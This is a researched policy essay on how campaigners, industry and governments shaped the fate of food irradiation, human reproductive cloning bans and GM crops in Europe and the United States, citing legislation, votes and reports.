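In June 1989, the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, announced that the government would allow irradiated food, which Britain still banned. He called irradiation "a useful additional weapon" for food safety (Hansard, *Irradiation of food*). When the European Parliament voted on irradiation later that year, a junior minister said the vote had no implications for British policy (Hansard, 1989).

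The government did less well with the public. Foster (1990) wrote in *The Impact of Consumer Acceptance on Trade in Irradiated Foods* that no other recent food issue had divided consumer organisations so sharply. Foster thought consumers' attitudes had hardened because nobody they respected was making the case for irradiation. Britain went on to legalise irradiation of fruit, vegetables, cereals and poultry, one of the widest ranges in Europe, but its food companies barely used the permission.

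Germany had done much of the early research but became one of irradiation's firmest opponents, and its government worked hard to keep irradiated food off the market. France, Belgium and the Netherlands were Europe's main users. Because food was supposed to move freely between member countries, the EU needed common rules, which its members argued about for ten years. The first proposal would have allowed nine kinds of food throughout the EU. By the time the EU adopted two directives in February 1999, only one was left: dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of the EU legal framework on food irradiation* (2021).

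For any other food, each country could keep its own permission or ban until the EU agreed on a full list. The European Union's *Directive 1999/2/EC* (1999) set four conditions for adding a food to that list. Irradiation had to meet "a reasonable technological need", pose no health hazard, benefit the consumer and not be used as a substitute for hygiene. The last condition addressed the consumer groups' main complaint, which had some basis, since in the late 1980s investigators had caught companies using European irradiation plants to clean up contaminated seafood.

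### How the label worked

Irradiated chicken sold in the United States carries the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation" and a symbol called the radura, which resembles a flower. Companies disliked the symbol because they thought any label would frighten customers, while Michael Colby of Food and Water Inc. thought the flower was too friendly and wanted something closer to the radiation warning sign.

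The label lets shoppers refuse irradiated food, and a shop that expects them to refuse has little reason to stock it. Producers who kill germs with steam or chemicals don't have to tell shoppers, so the label singles out irradiated food, and shoppers may well read it as a warning. As with GM ingredients, companies avoided the food before they knew whether shoppers would refuse it.

American labeling law makes an exception for irradiated ingredients. A jar of irradiated pepper needs a label, but a sausage seasoned with the same pepper does not. Restaurants don't have to tell their customers either. Spices became by far the largest use of food irradiation in the country. The exemption may be one reason, but spices are also well suited to the treatment. They are often full of bacteria, and their taste changes less than meat's because they are dry.

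Europe provides a better test because it closed a similar gap. A 1989 EU law required labels on irradiated food, but most countries took this to exclude products that contained only a little irradiated spice. The 1999 directives required a label for any irradiated ingredient, even in tiny amounts, and all food on sale had to comply by March 2001. That August, the European Commission's *Communication on foods and food ingredients authorised for treatment with ionising radiation* (2001) noted signs that manufacturers were using less irradiated spice, and attributed this to the labels and stricter checks. According to the 2021 evaluation, most countries saw their steepest decline in the years just after the directives took effect. EU plants now irradiate only a few hundred tonnes of herbs and spices a year, while Europeans eat more than 300,000 tonnes.

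The spices and the treatment were the same before and after 2001. Changing a label costs between 225 and 9,000 euros per product, too little to explain the decline. Manufacturers feared how customers would react, though the Commission found no evidence that customers would have rejected the food. But its evidence about manufacturers' motives is thin. Only five food companies' representatives answered the survey, compared with 20 from the irradiation industry, which has long blamed the label. Consumer groups declined to take part.

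Some companies sold irradiated products without labelling them. In June 2002 the British government tested 138 dietary supplements and found that 58 were irradiated or contained an irradiated ingredient. None of the 58 was labelled as irradiated, and all were illegal in Britain. Some sellers may not have known what their suppliers had done, but the result suggests that irradiation was useful to the trade as long as it went undisclosed.

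Frogs' legs are the exception, since they carry the label and still make up most of the food irradiated in the EU. The Commission wrote in 2001 that frogs' legs in France are always irradiated, because the way they are collected and prepared leaves them contaminated. Shoppers there therefore have no untreated version to choose instead. A label deters buyers much more when an unlabelled version of the same food is sold alongside.

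### The failed attempt to widen the EU list

The 1999 directive required the Commission to propose a full list of permitted foods by the end of 2000. The European Parliament and the member states would both have to approve it. In September 2000 the Commission asked consumer groups and industry what the list should include. It suggested foods that at least one country already irradiated in substantial amounts, such as dried fruit, cereal flakes, egg white, shrimps and frogs' legs.

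It received 33 replies. Consumer organisations opposed the additions and said that longer shelf life benefited producers, not consumers. The irradiation industry and the US government wanted a much longer list, but most of the food industry sided with the consumer groups. Producers of meat, potatoes, dried fruit, milk products, cereal flakes and tea asked the Commission to leave their products out, mainly because they expected customers to react badly. The industry's European confederation feared that a long list would damage irradiation's image.

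These replies made it hard to show a "technological need". The Commission treated existing use as a sign of need, so when companies were afraid to irradiate a food, irradiation appeared unnecessary. Supporters of irradiation objected that low use reflected social and economic pressures and was poor evidence of whether the method was needed. They had a point, but the industry had asked not to have irradiation, so the Commission could hardly insist that the industry needed it.

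In August 2001 the Commission set out three options: add only shrimps and frogs' legs, add the longer list it had suggested, or leave the list as it was. It chose none of them and called for a wider debate. Parliament gave the file to Hiltrud Breyer, a German Green. In *Report on the Commission communication on foods and food ingredients*, Breyer (2002) argued that irradiation could hide poor hygiene, endanger workers and encourage long-distance transport of food. Breyer also warned that terrorists might steal radioactive material from irradiation plants. Carstens (2002) reported that the head of a Belgian irradiation company accused Breyer of "factually incorrect claims".

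The environment committee unanimously passed Breyer's text but kept the longer list as an option. The full Parliament was stricter, voting 214 to 182 on 17 December 2002 to allow no additions until there was adequate research on safety, according to Public Citizen's *Consumers Win as European Parliament Rejects Expanded Food Irradiation* (2002), a statement from an American group with a lobbyist in Brussels. The whole resolution then passed 269 to 180, with five abstentions (Agence Europe, 2002).

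If 17 members had switched sides, the stricter amendment would have failed. The resolution had no legal force, but the Commission never proposed a list and the wider debate never took place. Campaigners helped bring about that result, though their opposition was weak. With most food producers opposed, even a successful proposal might have added little beyond shrimps and frogs' legs. The countries that ate most of the frogs' legs already allowed them to be irradiated.

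Dried herbs, spices and seasonings are still the only irradiated foods that every EU country must accept. EFSA's 2011 review answered many of Parliament's safety questions, but nobody reopened the list. At the time of the 2021 evaluation, six countries kept national lists of other permitted foods. Food Safety News confirms that the label is still compulsory. Promoters are still trying to increase the use of irradiation, with another project reported in *IAEA project to look at edible insect safety* (Whitworth, 2026).

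### Irradiated beef in American shops

American supermarkets gave irradiated meat its most serious trial when several chains began selling irradiated ground beef after beef irradiation became legal. One of them, Wegmans, told customers in a pamphlet with pictures of happy families that they could stop worrying about *E. coli* and eat their hamburgers juicy and red again. The pamphlet did not mention the long dispute over the technology.

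The best record of what followed is *Food Irradiation: A Gross Failure* (2006), in which two opponents of irradiation, Food & Water Watch and the Center for Food Safety, collected statements by scientists, companies and officials. The Pick 'n Save chain in Milwaukee dropped SureBeam's beef in 2001, and the chain's spokesperson said there had been "absolutely no consumer acceptance". By 2006, 15 large grocery chains had stopped selling irradiated ground beef. The Dairy Queen restaurants had stopped too, and only about half the shops of Publix, a large south-eastern chain, still carried it.

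Price was one obstacle. In 2000 the FDA repeated industry estimates that irradiation would add three to five cents to a pound of meat. In 2003 one supermarket charged $2.99 a pound for SureBeam's beef, 20 per cent more than the $2.49 it charged for its own. At a Wegmans store in Pennsylvania in October 2005, irradiated frozen patties cost $3.50 a pound, while the only other frozen patties, which came in a bigger pack, cost $2.50.

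Schools could have provided a large market without any shopper having to choose irradiated food. In May 2003 the Department of Agriculture lifted its ban on irradiated beef in the national school lunch programme, which fed 27 million children. In 2004 it asked for bids three times. The only supplier to bid wanted at least $2.07 a pound, while the programme was paying $1.73 for ordinary beef, and the department turned it down each time. Few school districts had asked for irradiated beef. A new irradiation plant near Philadelphia, which would have treated the meat, closed in spring 2005 after 18 months. Residents had fought the plant, but the report by Food & Water Watch and its partner attributes the closure largely to the lost school contract.

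SureBeam went into liquidation in January 2004. A former vice-president said that all the food it treated would have filled less than half the capacity of a single plant, and that it had needed to grow by 300 to 400 per cent to cover its costs. The market shrank, but American plants were still irradiating some meat and poultry in 2010.

### Cost, taste and weak demand

A cobalt plant costs between 2.5 and 10 million euros to build, according to the Commission's evaluation, and food companies have to truck their products to and from it. But the cost per kilogram falls as a plant gets busier, because cobalt gives off radiation whether or not food is being treated. SureBeam's beef was expensive partly because so few people bought it. If boycott threats kept large companies away in the 1990s, they also helped keep the price high later, so cost and protest are not entirely separate explanations.

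Taste mattered for meat. In 2003 testers at *Consumer Reports* noticed a slight off-taste, which they compared to singed hair, in most of the irradiated beef and chicken they tried. They could detect it in the beef even through a bun, ketchup and lettuce. The opponents' 2006 report quotes many similar findings, but the opponents chose the worst ones, often from trained panels looking for faults. Taste can't explain the decline of irradiated spices in Europe, or the reluctance to irradiate fruit, which sold well in some shop trials when irradiated.

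Cheaper alternatives also limited demand. Cooking a hamburger thoroughly kills the same bacteria, as *Consumer Reports* pointed out, and most Americans already believed that their meat was safe. A researcher in the irradiation business concluded that consumers were "apathetic" and would neither seek out irradiated food nor avoid it. If that is right, companies in the early 1990s overestimated the danger of a boycott, but would have struggled to profit from irradiated meat even without one.

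*A Gross Failure* supports both sides of the argument. It lists four years of petitions and comments to the FDA, but attributes irradiated food's failure mainly to bad taste and high prices. This favours the commercial explanation, because the report's sponsors had an incentive to claim that they had beaten the industry. It is weaker evidence than a true admission against interest, though, because they also wanted readers to find irradiated food disgusting.

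Campaigners probably delayed the first real attempt to sell irradiated meat in America by several years, but they were not the main reason it failed. The evidence that they mattered is stronger for European spices. Manufacturers there used irradiation until they had to print the word on the packet, and consumer groups had spent years making that word frightening. Campaigners deserve less credit for the labelling rule itself, because governments also wanted a common rule for trade.

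The 2006 report ends by warning that the industry might recover if the public stopped paying attention. The public in Europe did stop, and by 2021 many of the consumer groups that had fought irradiation had dropped the subject, and few young people in Britain had heard of it. Companies still kept reducing the amount of food they irradiated.

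## Case history: how human reproductive cloning came to be banned

Irradiated food was legal but few companies sold it, whereas governments banned human reproductive cloning years before anybody could do it, mostly without pressure from a mass campaign. They fought much harder over research cloning, and that dispute prevented a binding global treaty on cloning.

### The first reactions to Dolly

News of Dolly leaked on 23 February 1997. President Clinton called human cloning "morally unacceptable", and in early March he barred federal funding for it and asked private laboratories to hold off. Britain's fertility regulator soon declared that the technique needed a licence and that it would not issue one for treatment (*Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning*). Other governments rushed to ban human cloning or to say that they already had, according to *Human reproductive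 cloning* by the Stanford law professor Henry Greely (2020).

These first decisions took days or weeks, which left nobody time to organise pressure, so campaigners can hardly have caused them. Ministers already knew the objections, because theologians and critics of biotechnology had argued against human cloning for decades.

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, also condemned reproductive cloning in a declaration that November, and the World Health Organization passed resolutions against it, but none of these texts were binding. The first binding agreement was a 1998 Council of Europe protocol, which prohibits "any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another". *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) reported that only 23 of the Council's 47 member states had ratified the protocol. Some members that had not ratified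 it ban cloning under their own laws, including Britain and Germany, which never signed it.

### Britain's emergency act of 2001

Britain's 1990 law on embryos defined an embryo as the product of fertilisation, and a cloned embryo is never fertilised. In 2001 Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the Pro-Life Alliance, a campaign group, asked the High Court to declare that the law therefore did not cover cloned embryos. The group opposed cloning, but it wanted this ruling because leaving cloning unregulated would force Parliament to legislate again. It hoped the new law would also protect embryos in laboratories.

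The High Court agreed in November 2001. Within three weeks Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act, which made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. The maximum sentence was ten years in prison. The Act did not ban cloning for research. Higher courts overturned the ruling after the ban had become law.

This is one of the most direct links between a campaign group and a cloning law, because Parliament would have had no reason to hurry without the lawsuit. But the group got little of what it wanted. The regulator had already said it would refuse a licence to anyone who tried to clone a baby, so the Act mainly made doing so a crime. British scientists could still clone embryos for research.

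### How many countries have a ban

In 2004 UNESCO counted 21 countries that explicitly prohibited reproductive cloning by law and eight more that interpreted older laws as prohibiting it, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* (2004). An undated list in *Human Cloning Policies*, by the Center for Genetics and Society, a Californian group that campaigns for limits on human genetic engineering, gives a total of about 46. In 2007 law experts at the UN University counted 50, according to BioEdge's *UN group calls for ban on cloned babies*. That was about a quarter of the UN's members. It is the latest reliable figure, and the number has probably risen since.

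These counts understate how many governments would stop a cloner. Pattinson and Caulfield (2004), in *Variations and voids*, surveyed thirty countries and found seven without legislation, but warned against assuming that those seven had no regulation. A health ministry can close a clinic without a special law. But Langlois notes that most of the laws refer specifically to the technique that produced Dolly, so a cloner with a newer method might escape them.

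### Why the United States has no federal ban

Members of Congress from both parties introduced cloning bills after Dolly, but none became law, according to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*. Hardly anyone in Congress defended reproductive cloning, but members disagreed about research cloning. The House of Representatives passed a ban on both kinds in 2001, but it stalled in the Senate, as Agres reported in *Cloning crackdown?*. The House passed another bill in 2003, which also stalled in the Senate.

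Many senators wanted to outlaw cloned babies but protect research on cloned embryos, which patients' groups hoped would lead to cures. Opponents of abortion could not accept that compromise, because a law that let scientists create cloned embryos but banned anyone from implanting them would in effect require somebody to destroy them. Both sides preferred having no law to passing the one their opponents wanted.

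Anyone who tries to clone a person in the United States still faces obstacles. California and several other states ban reproductive cloning, and the FDA claims authority over any attempt. In 2001 the agency stopped work at a laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, that belonged to Clonaid, the Raëlians' company.

### Who campaigned

Religious groups did the most to oppose cloning. The Catholic Church, which regards embryos as human beings, opposed both reproductive and research cloning, and groups such as C-Fam, a conservative Catholic organisation, lobbied delegates at the UN. Some feminists also opposed research cloning, including Judy Norsigian of the women's health group Our Bodies Ourselves. Friends of the Earth in the United States also supported a ban, although cloning was a side issue for environmentalists.

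Patients' groups such as the Parkinson's Action Network campaigned to keep research cloning legal. Scientists formed a global coalition for the same purpose, backed by about 50 Nobel laureates. One Western European diplomat told the Center for Public Integrity that scientists had never been so involved in a UN debate.

Most of this was lobbying by professionals. Opponents had no shops to boycott or crops to trample, and nobody seems to have organised anything on the scale of Austria's petition against genetic engineering. There was little need to, because the public already opposed cloning children. Progress Educational Trust's *The case against human cloning*, an article hostile to cloning, says public opinion has "always been squarely opposed" to it. Politicians who voted for a ban therefore risked almost nothing.

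The scientists' position probably mattered more than any protest could have. Lorenzi reported in *Ban reproductive cloning, scientists urge UN* that 63 national science academies urged the UN to ban reproductive cloning everywhere while allowing research cloning. They had good medical reasons, but they also had an interest in a ban, because condemning cloned babies could reassure the public about cloned embryos. Unlike genetically modified soybeans, which Monsanto defended, reproductive cloning had no sizeable company fighting for it, and America's biotechnology trade association backed a ban too.

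### The UN negotiations of 2001–2005

In 2001 France and Germany asked the UN for a binding treaty against reproductive cloning. They left out research cloning, although both prohibited it at home, because they knew governments would never agree on it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, they wanted to secure a ban that nearly everyone supported and leave the harder questions for later.

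The Vatican, which has observer status at the UN, was the first to propose that the treaty cover research cloning too, and the United States and Spain took up the demand. When a UN committee met in early 2002, the American delegate called creating embryos for destruction "an equal affront to human life and dignity", according to C-Fam's *Franco-German Partial-Cloning Ban Faces Broad Opposition at UN*. Italy added the practical argument that once laboratories hold large numbers of cloned embryos, nobody can rule out that one will end up in a womb. This argument has some merit, since transferring an embryo is a routine procedure in any fertility clinic.

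By the autumn of 2002 about 40 countries wanted the wider ban. The German parliament, uneasy about a treaty that seemed to condone research cloning, told the government to change its position. Two rival texts came before the UN in 2003, and the UN's *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning* lists their supporters. Costa Rica's resolution to ban all human cloning had 45 sponsors, including the United States, Italy, Spain and many small states. Belgium's text, which left research cloning to each country, had 14 sponsors, including Britain, China and Japan.

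Undecided countries held the deciding votes. Most Islamic governments had not formed a policy on cloning, and leading theologians had not ruled on research cloning. Some African delegations thought the UN should spend its time on poverty and AIDS. In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic states, moved to put off the debate for two years. France and Germany voted for the delay because they expected bitter and useless negotiations, and the motion passed by one vote. The General Assembly later cut the delay to a year.

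| Date | Question | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2003 | Put off the debate (legal committee) | 80 | 79 | 15 |
| February 2005 | Non-binding declaration (legal committee) | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| March 2005 | Non-binding declaration (General Assembly) | 84 | 34 | 37 |

When the debate resumed, neither side could get the treaty it wanted, and Italy drafted a compromise, according to The Scientist's *UN proposes cloning compromise*. The resulting declaration, which has no legal force, asks governments to ban all human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and with protecting human life. Because of that wording, a government can read the declaration as a total ban, or continue to allow research cloning if it thinks this doesn't offend human dignity. A diplomat admitted that the ambiguity was intentional, according to McCook's *UN bans reproductive cloning*.

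Even the declaration divided the sponsors of the original plan, with Germany voting for it and France against. Spain, which had co-sponsored the total ban in 2003, also voted against the declaration, after a change of government.

### What the wider demand cost

Supporters of a total ban could win votes in the General Assembly, but a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it. Britain had said it would never join a treaty against research cloning. Diplomats expected Japan, China, South Korea, Singapore and India to stay out too. These were among the countries best equipped to clone a person. The United States might not have ratified the treaty it was demanding, because its Senate would not pass such a ban. A Western European diplomat predicted in 2004 that talks on a total ban would produce only a convention that a few states ratified.

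Dolly's creator, Ian Wilmut, accused the Americans of "missing the opportunity to make reproductive cloning illegal all around the world". UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* reports that Britain's delegate blamed "intransigence". Both had a stake in research cloning, but the Center for Genetics and Society, which has no such stake and had wanted a treaty, gives much the same account.

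It is less certain that the French and German treaty would have succeeded otherwise. Its sponsors claimed that every country except the United States supported it, according to C-Fam's *UN to Reach Final Decision on Human Cloning*, but more than twenty countries criticised it in early 2002. Without American lobbying, some of these would probably have accepted a narrow treaty, because they did not object to what it prohibited. The treaty might then have led some of the many countries without cloning laws to pass them, as France and Germany intended.

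Religious campaigners preferred no treaty to a narrow one, which they thought would have endorsed killing embryos. C-Fam's *UN General Assembly Calls on Nations to Ban All Forms* presented the declaration as a call for the full ban. But the declaration stopped no research in the countries that wanted to do it. Britain's ambassador responded by pointing to more than $2 billion of new government money for biotechnology, including stem cell research.

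Some diplomats told the Center for Public Integrity that the White House wanted a total ban to please religious conservatives at home. An American official denied this. If the diplomats were right, the best-documented effect of popular campaigning on the UN talks was to help prevent a treaty against reproductive cloning, the one kind of cloning that almost everyone opposed.

Deadlock at the UN left human cloning legal wherever it had not been banned, whereas stalemate in the EU had kept GM crops out because they needed approval first.

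The two sides were also arguing over a technique that did not yet work. In early 2004 the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk reported that he had cloned human embryos and taken stem cells from them. British diplomats had already warned that a ban would deny treatments to millions of people, and Hwang's announcement made such treatments seem close. By December 2005 his work had turned out to be fraudulent. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team in Oregon finally got stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013. By then researchers could turn ordinary skin cells into similar stem cells without eggs or embryos, and had much less use for cloning. The total ban's supporters had given up a treaty to stop a line of research that lost most of its importance anyway.

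### Deadlock at UNESCO

UNESCO revived the effort to secure an international ban in 2008, after the UN University had warned that cloned babies were inevitable without one. According to Langlois, who attended several of the meetings, a working group of independent experts recommended a binding convention in 2008, called it premature in 2009 and recommended it again in 2010. Government representatives, who sat on a separate committee, feared a repeat of the UN quarrel. The American delegation was puzzled to find the idea "back on the table". Germany also opposed a convention, and one expert asked why it now considered one premature when it had proposed one in 2001.

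In 2011 the experts split. Some members wanted a vote, but the chair refused because the committee had always worked by consensus, which gave every member a veto. The public session on cloning at that meeting lasted little more than an hour, and UNESCO then dropped the subject.

The experts called for a binding ban again in 2015, and this time the government committee welcomed the idea as "pertinent and timely". But nobody began drafting one, and the work programme for 2016–17 did not mention cloning. *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning*, a 2026 review, confirms that there is still no binding worldwide rule. Langlois blames the format of the meetings as well as the subject, and thinks workshops where countries compared their laws might have achieved more. That may be so, but few governments wanted to try again after the UN vote, and no campaign was pressing them to.

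### The claimed births

In the years after Dolly, several people announced that they would clone a child. The physicist Richard Seed appears to have done nothing. The fertility specialists Severino Antinori, in Rome, and Panayiotis Zavos, in Kentucky, each claimed to have started pregnancies but never reported a birth. Clonaid moved to the Bahamas after the FDA stopped its laboratory. In December 2002 it announced the first cloned child, a girl it called Eve, and by 2004 it claimed 14.

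The would-be cloners probably did more for the bans than most campaigners did, because governments could now point to named people who meant to clone a human. Isasi, Knoppers and colleagues (2004), in *Legal and Ethical Approaches to Stem Cell and Cloning Research*, write that Dolly and the would-be cloners, including Antinori and the Raëlians, "galvanized the political will" of individual countries.

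But the claims did not end the argument over research cloning. American opponents of cloning hoped the Eve announcement would push a total ban through the new Congress in 2003, but the Senate stalled as before. Since even a reported birth did not make either side accept the other's bill, a better campaign for a total ban would probably have failed too.

Scientists did not believe Clonaid, and newspapers gradually lost interest in such announcements. When Zavos claimed in 2009 to have transferred cloned embryos into women, the embryologist Azim Surani accused him of breaking a "universally-accepted ban" (quoted in First Things, *Sound and Ethical Fury Against Human Cloning Signifying Nothing*, 2009). No universal legal ban existed. Surani was describing a professional rule, which he justified by citing the abnormal embryos seen in animal experiments.

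### Why nobody seems to have tried

The bans on reproductive cloning passed because the public and the medical profession disapproved of it and no industry stood to lose. Research cloning is a useful comparison because it starts with the same technique and many of the same groups fought it in the same parliaments. But research cloning had the support of scientists, patients and investors. Britain had nearly 400 biotechnology companies in the early 2000s, and Singapore was building a research complex for 2,000 scientists. British officials denied that money influenced their position. Opponents failed to get a worldwide ban on research cloning, and several countries went on permitting it.

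It is harder to explain why nobody has openly cloned a child, which Greely calls "a real mystery". Mitalipov showed in 2013 that scientists could clone human embryos, and Chinese researchers had cloned monkeys by 2018. Yet as of 2020, Greely knew of nobody who had tried to use the method to make a baby, or had even announced a plan to do so since it became feasible.

Law is part of the explanation. The FDA stopped one laboratory, but Clonaid moved, and many countries have never had a ban. Greely notes that cloning announcements stopped between the early 2000s and 2020 even though the laws changed little, so the laws can't explain why they stopped.

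Professional norms kept reputable scientists from trying to clone a person. Mitalipov had cloned embryos in his laboratory but made no attempt to start a pregnancy. Norms don't restrain everyone, though. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had defied a similar taboo by editing the genes of embryos that became two babies. A third was born later. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, which may have deterred others.

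He Jiankui's example suggests that danger and weak demand do more to prevent human cloning than law or disapproval alone. Most attempts to clone monkeys had failed, so a doctor who tried it with women could expect many lost pregnancies and perhaps very sick babies, which would be hard to hide and would ruin any business. There are also few likely customers. Infertile couples have other treatments, and although Greely points out that grieving parents and vain billionaires still exist, a clone would give them only a genetic copy. Greely suspects that gene editing drew attention away from cloning by offering the more attractive prospect of a child with improved genes.

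Campaigners can take little credit for the absence of cloned children. They helped make a few of the laws, and religious groups kept the subject on the agenda. Even if campaigners had done nothing, most of the countries with bans would probably still have passed them, and cloning would have been just as medically dangerous.

### Proposals in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 *MIT Technology Review* reported that John Schloendorn, the founder of the Californian start-up R3 Bio, had pitched "brainless clones" to serve as spare bodies. Such a clone would have too little brain to be conscious, and its owner could take organs from it or, in theory, have their own brain moved into it. R3 Bio had told the press that it was working on brainless monkey "organ sacks" as an alternative to animal testing, and that its investors included the billionaire Tim Draper.

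Tangermann's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* reports that the company called any allegation that it intended to create human clones "categorically false", though a co-founder reserved the right to hold "hypothetical futuristic discussions". The company says on its website that it works with microscopic structures in cell culture, not live primates, according to Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026). There is no evidence that anyone has attempted the procedure. Jose Cibelli, who tried to clone human embryos in the early 2000s, told the magazine that a woman would have to agree to carry an abnormal fetus because no artificial womb exists.

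The proposal would avoid one old objection, that a cloned child would suffer from being somebody's copy, because there would be no conscious child. It would still endanger the pregnant woman, and it would still be illegal, at least in countries such as Britain that forbid placing a cloned embryo in a woman for any purpose.

In July 2026 the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson said that he had cloned himself "as a newborn". The procedure had only reprogrammed some of his cells into stem cells (Landymore, 2026, *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*) and did not involve an embryo.

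The taboo on gene-edited babies faces a more serious challenge than the one on cloning. A San Francisco company called Preventive is working towards the birth of a gene-edited baby, with backing from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025). A New York start-up, Origin Genomics, wants to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026). Three scientific and industry organisations had already called for a ten-year worldwide ban in May 2025, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Preventive and Origin Genomics have a medical purpose that many parents might pay for, which the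 would-be cloners of 2002 lacked, and neither company proposes to clone a child.

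## Comparisons between countries and between firms

Another way to judge the campaigns is to compare places or companies that treated the same technology differently. The usual comparison is between the United States and Europe, where Monsanto introduced the same soybean at about the same time. Comparing German drug companies with one another is closer to like-for-like, because in the 1980s they worked in the same country and faced the same protest movement but made different choices.

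### Why America accepted GM crops and Europe did not

By 2004 American farmers were planting GM varieties on 85 per cent of their soybean land, 76 per cent of their cotton land and 45 per cent of their maize land. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *U.S. vs. EU* (2005) estimates that three-quarters of the processed food sold in the US contained ingredients from GM crops, mostly without shoppers realising it. Stephan (2012), in *Revisiting the Transatlantic Divergence over GMOs*, reviews political-economic, institutional and cultural explanations for the difference between the US and Europe over GM crops, and favours the cultural ones.

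Political-economic explanations start from who stood to gain. Graff and colleagues argued in 2009 that strict rules suited Europe's chemical companies, which were better at making pesticides than GM seeds. The rules also shielded European farmers from cheap imports and helped campaign groups raise money. But Bayer and Syngenta sold GM seed around the world and had nothing to gain from losing their home market. In France, both the government and the main farmers' organisations at first saw GM crops as a way to compete.

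Bernauer, Falkner, and Schurman and Munro offer a more convincing version, based on the supply chain. European food retailing was concentrated and exposed to boycotts, as Schurman argued, whereas the American companies that handled GM crops after they left the farm were more dispersed and had less to fear from shoppers. Most large American food companies also fought compulsory labels. These differences explain why public anger had more effect in Europe, but not why Americans were so seldom angry. In 2000, StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, was found in taco shells. The discovery started a debate about regulation, but the public soon lost interest.

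Institutional explanations are based on who had the power to block a crop. American companies deal with three federal agencies, which often require only a simple notification, and the states have little say. In the EU, national governments vote on each crop. Pollack and Shaffer add that early choices about regulation tend to become hard to reverse, and Jasanoff adds that agencies develop fixed habits about which objections count. American agencies look for scientific evidence of harm and tend to set aside ethical or economic complaints.

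This fits the stability of American policy since the 1980s much better than it fits what happened in Europe. Under the same directive, the EU approved crops until 1998 and then approved none for years, so something outside the rules must have changed. Voting rules also can't explain why supermarkets stopped using a soybean that the EU had already approved.

The cultural explanation is that Europeans tend to see farmland as part of nature and local dishes as part of who they are, while Americans revere wilderness and mostly want farms to produce cheap food. European campaigners could therefore present GM crops as a moral wrong, whereas American campaigners pointed mainly to uncertain risks to health and the environment. Vermont gives this explanation some support. Its small farms and mixed landscape resemble Europe's, and it was one of the few states to require labels on GM seed.

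Spain and Portugal don't fit the cultural explanation well. Both have strong food traditions, yet they had little public debate about GM crops and are the only EU countries that still grow them. Stephan concedes that nobody has convincingly explained this. Britain also fits poorly, because Stephan counts it among the strongholds of convenience food, yet its supermarkets were the first to drop GM ingredients.

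The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology attributes Europe's hostility largely to BSE and the other food scares. But according to Stephan, most Europeans already thought the technology harmful some years before the worst of the scares. If so, the scares strengthened an existing suspicion, though they could still have determined when supermarkets and ministers had to respond.

All of these explanations may be partly right. But the United States and Europe differ in all these ways at once, so comparing the two can't show how much each difference mattered. Comparing crops within North America is more useful, since buyers there stopped two GM crops while farmers went on planting others.

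### The GM potato

In 1996 Monsanto began selling the NewLeaf potato, which makes its own poison against the Colorado potato beetle. American farmers planted about 4,000 hectares that year and 20,000 in 1999, roughly 5 per cent of the country's potato land. In April 2000, Scott Kilman of The Wall Street Journal reported that McDonald's and other fast-food chains were quietly telling their suppliers to stop using it. J.R. Simplot, which made much of McDonald's french fries, and the crisp maker Frito-Lay told their farmers not to grow it. One of the country's largest growers stopped growing it after Procter & Gamble, which made Pringles, asked how soon he could supply only conventional potatoes.

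According to Kilman, most food executives thought the GM potato was safe but were afraid of their customers. They could also drop it easily, because nearly all American potatoes were still conventional. GM soybeans would have been much harder to drop, because they made up half the crop and soy derivatives were in many foods.

Monsanto withdrew the NewLeaf potato in 2001. *Monsanto drops its biotech potato* says output had fallen by about 80 per cent in 2000, while a news story reposted in GMWatch's *Where did Monsatan's potatoes go* says the area planted had shrunk by about half. Grist also reported that the potato never won more than 5 per cent of the seed market and that farmers disliked the price, and a potato glut had left many of them short of money. But the area planted had grown fivefold in three years and fell as soon as the big buyers refused it, so their refusal best explains the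 timing. Without that refusal, NewLeaf would probably have lasted longer, though perhaps only as a minor product.

People who ate the fries had no reason to defend the GM potato. *An Industry Perspective of All-native and Transgenic Potatoes* (2011) credits it with saving nearly 2 million pounds (about 900 tonnes) of insecticide, but points out that fast-food customers couldn't see this benefit. That can't be the only reason McDonald's rejected the potato, though. It also rejected a later GM potato from Simplot that bruised less and formed less of a possibly cancer-causing compound when fried, according to Agri Marketing's *McDonald's rejects new GMO potatoes, developer J.R. Simplot seeking other markets*.

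How much campaigners contributed is less clear. Kilman links the withdrawals to a growing campaign against GM food in America and abroad, but reports no threats against McDonald's, which refused to discuss its policy. The chain also had restaurants all over Europe, where the campaign was much stronger.

### GM wheat and the export market

Monsanto also developed a wheat that tolerated its weedkiller Roundup, and applied for approval in the United States and Canada. It postponed the project on 10 May 2004, although nobody had banned the wheat. The Canadian Wheat Board (2004), the farmer-controlled body that sold western Canada's wheat abroad, said that the customers who had bought 87 per cent of the previous year's spring wheat would not buy GM wheat. Canada had no system for keeping GM wheat apart from other wheat well enough to satisfy those customers.

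The board said it would support any GM crop that brought farmers a net benefit, and it wanted the government to weigh costs and benefits before approving one. It objected to GM wheat because if a few farmers planted it, all the others could lose their customers. The Mail & Guardian reported that growers in the United States had the same fear about customers in Europe and Japan.

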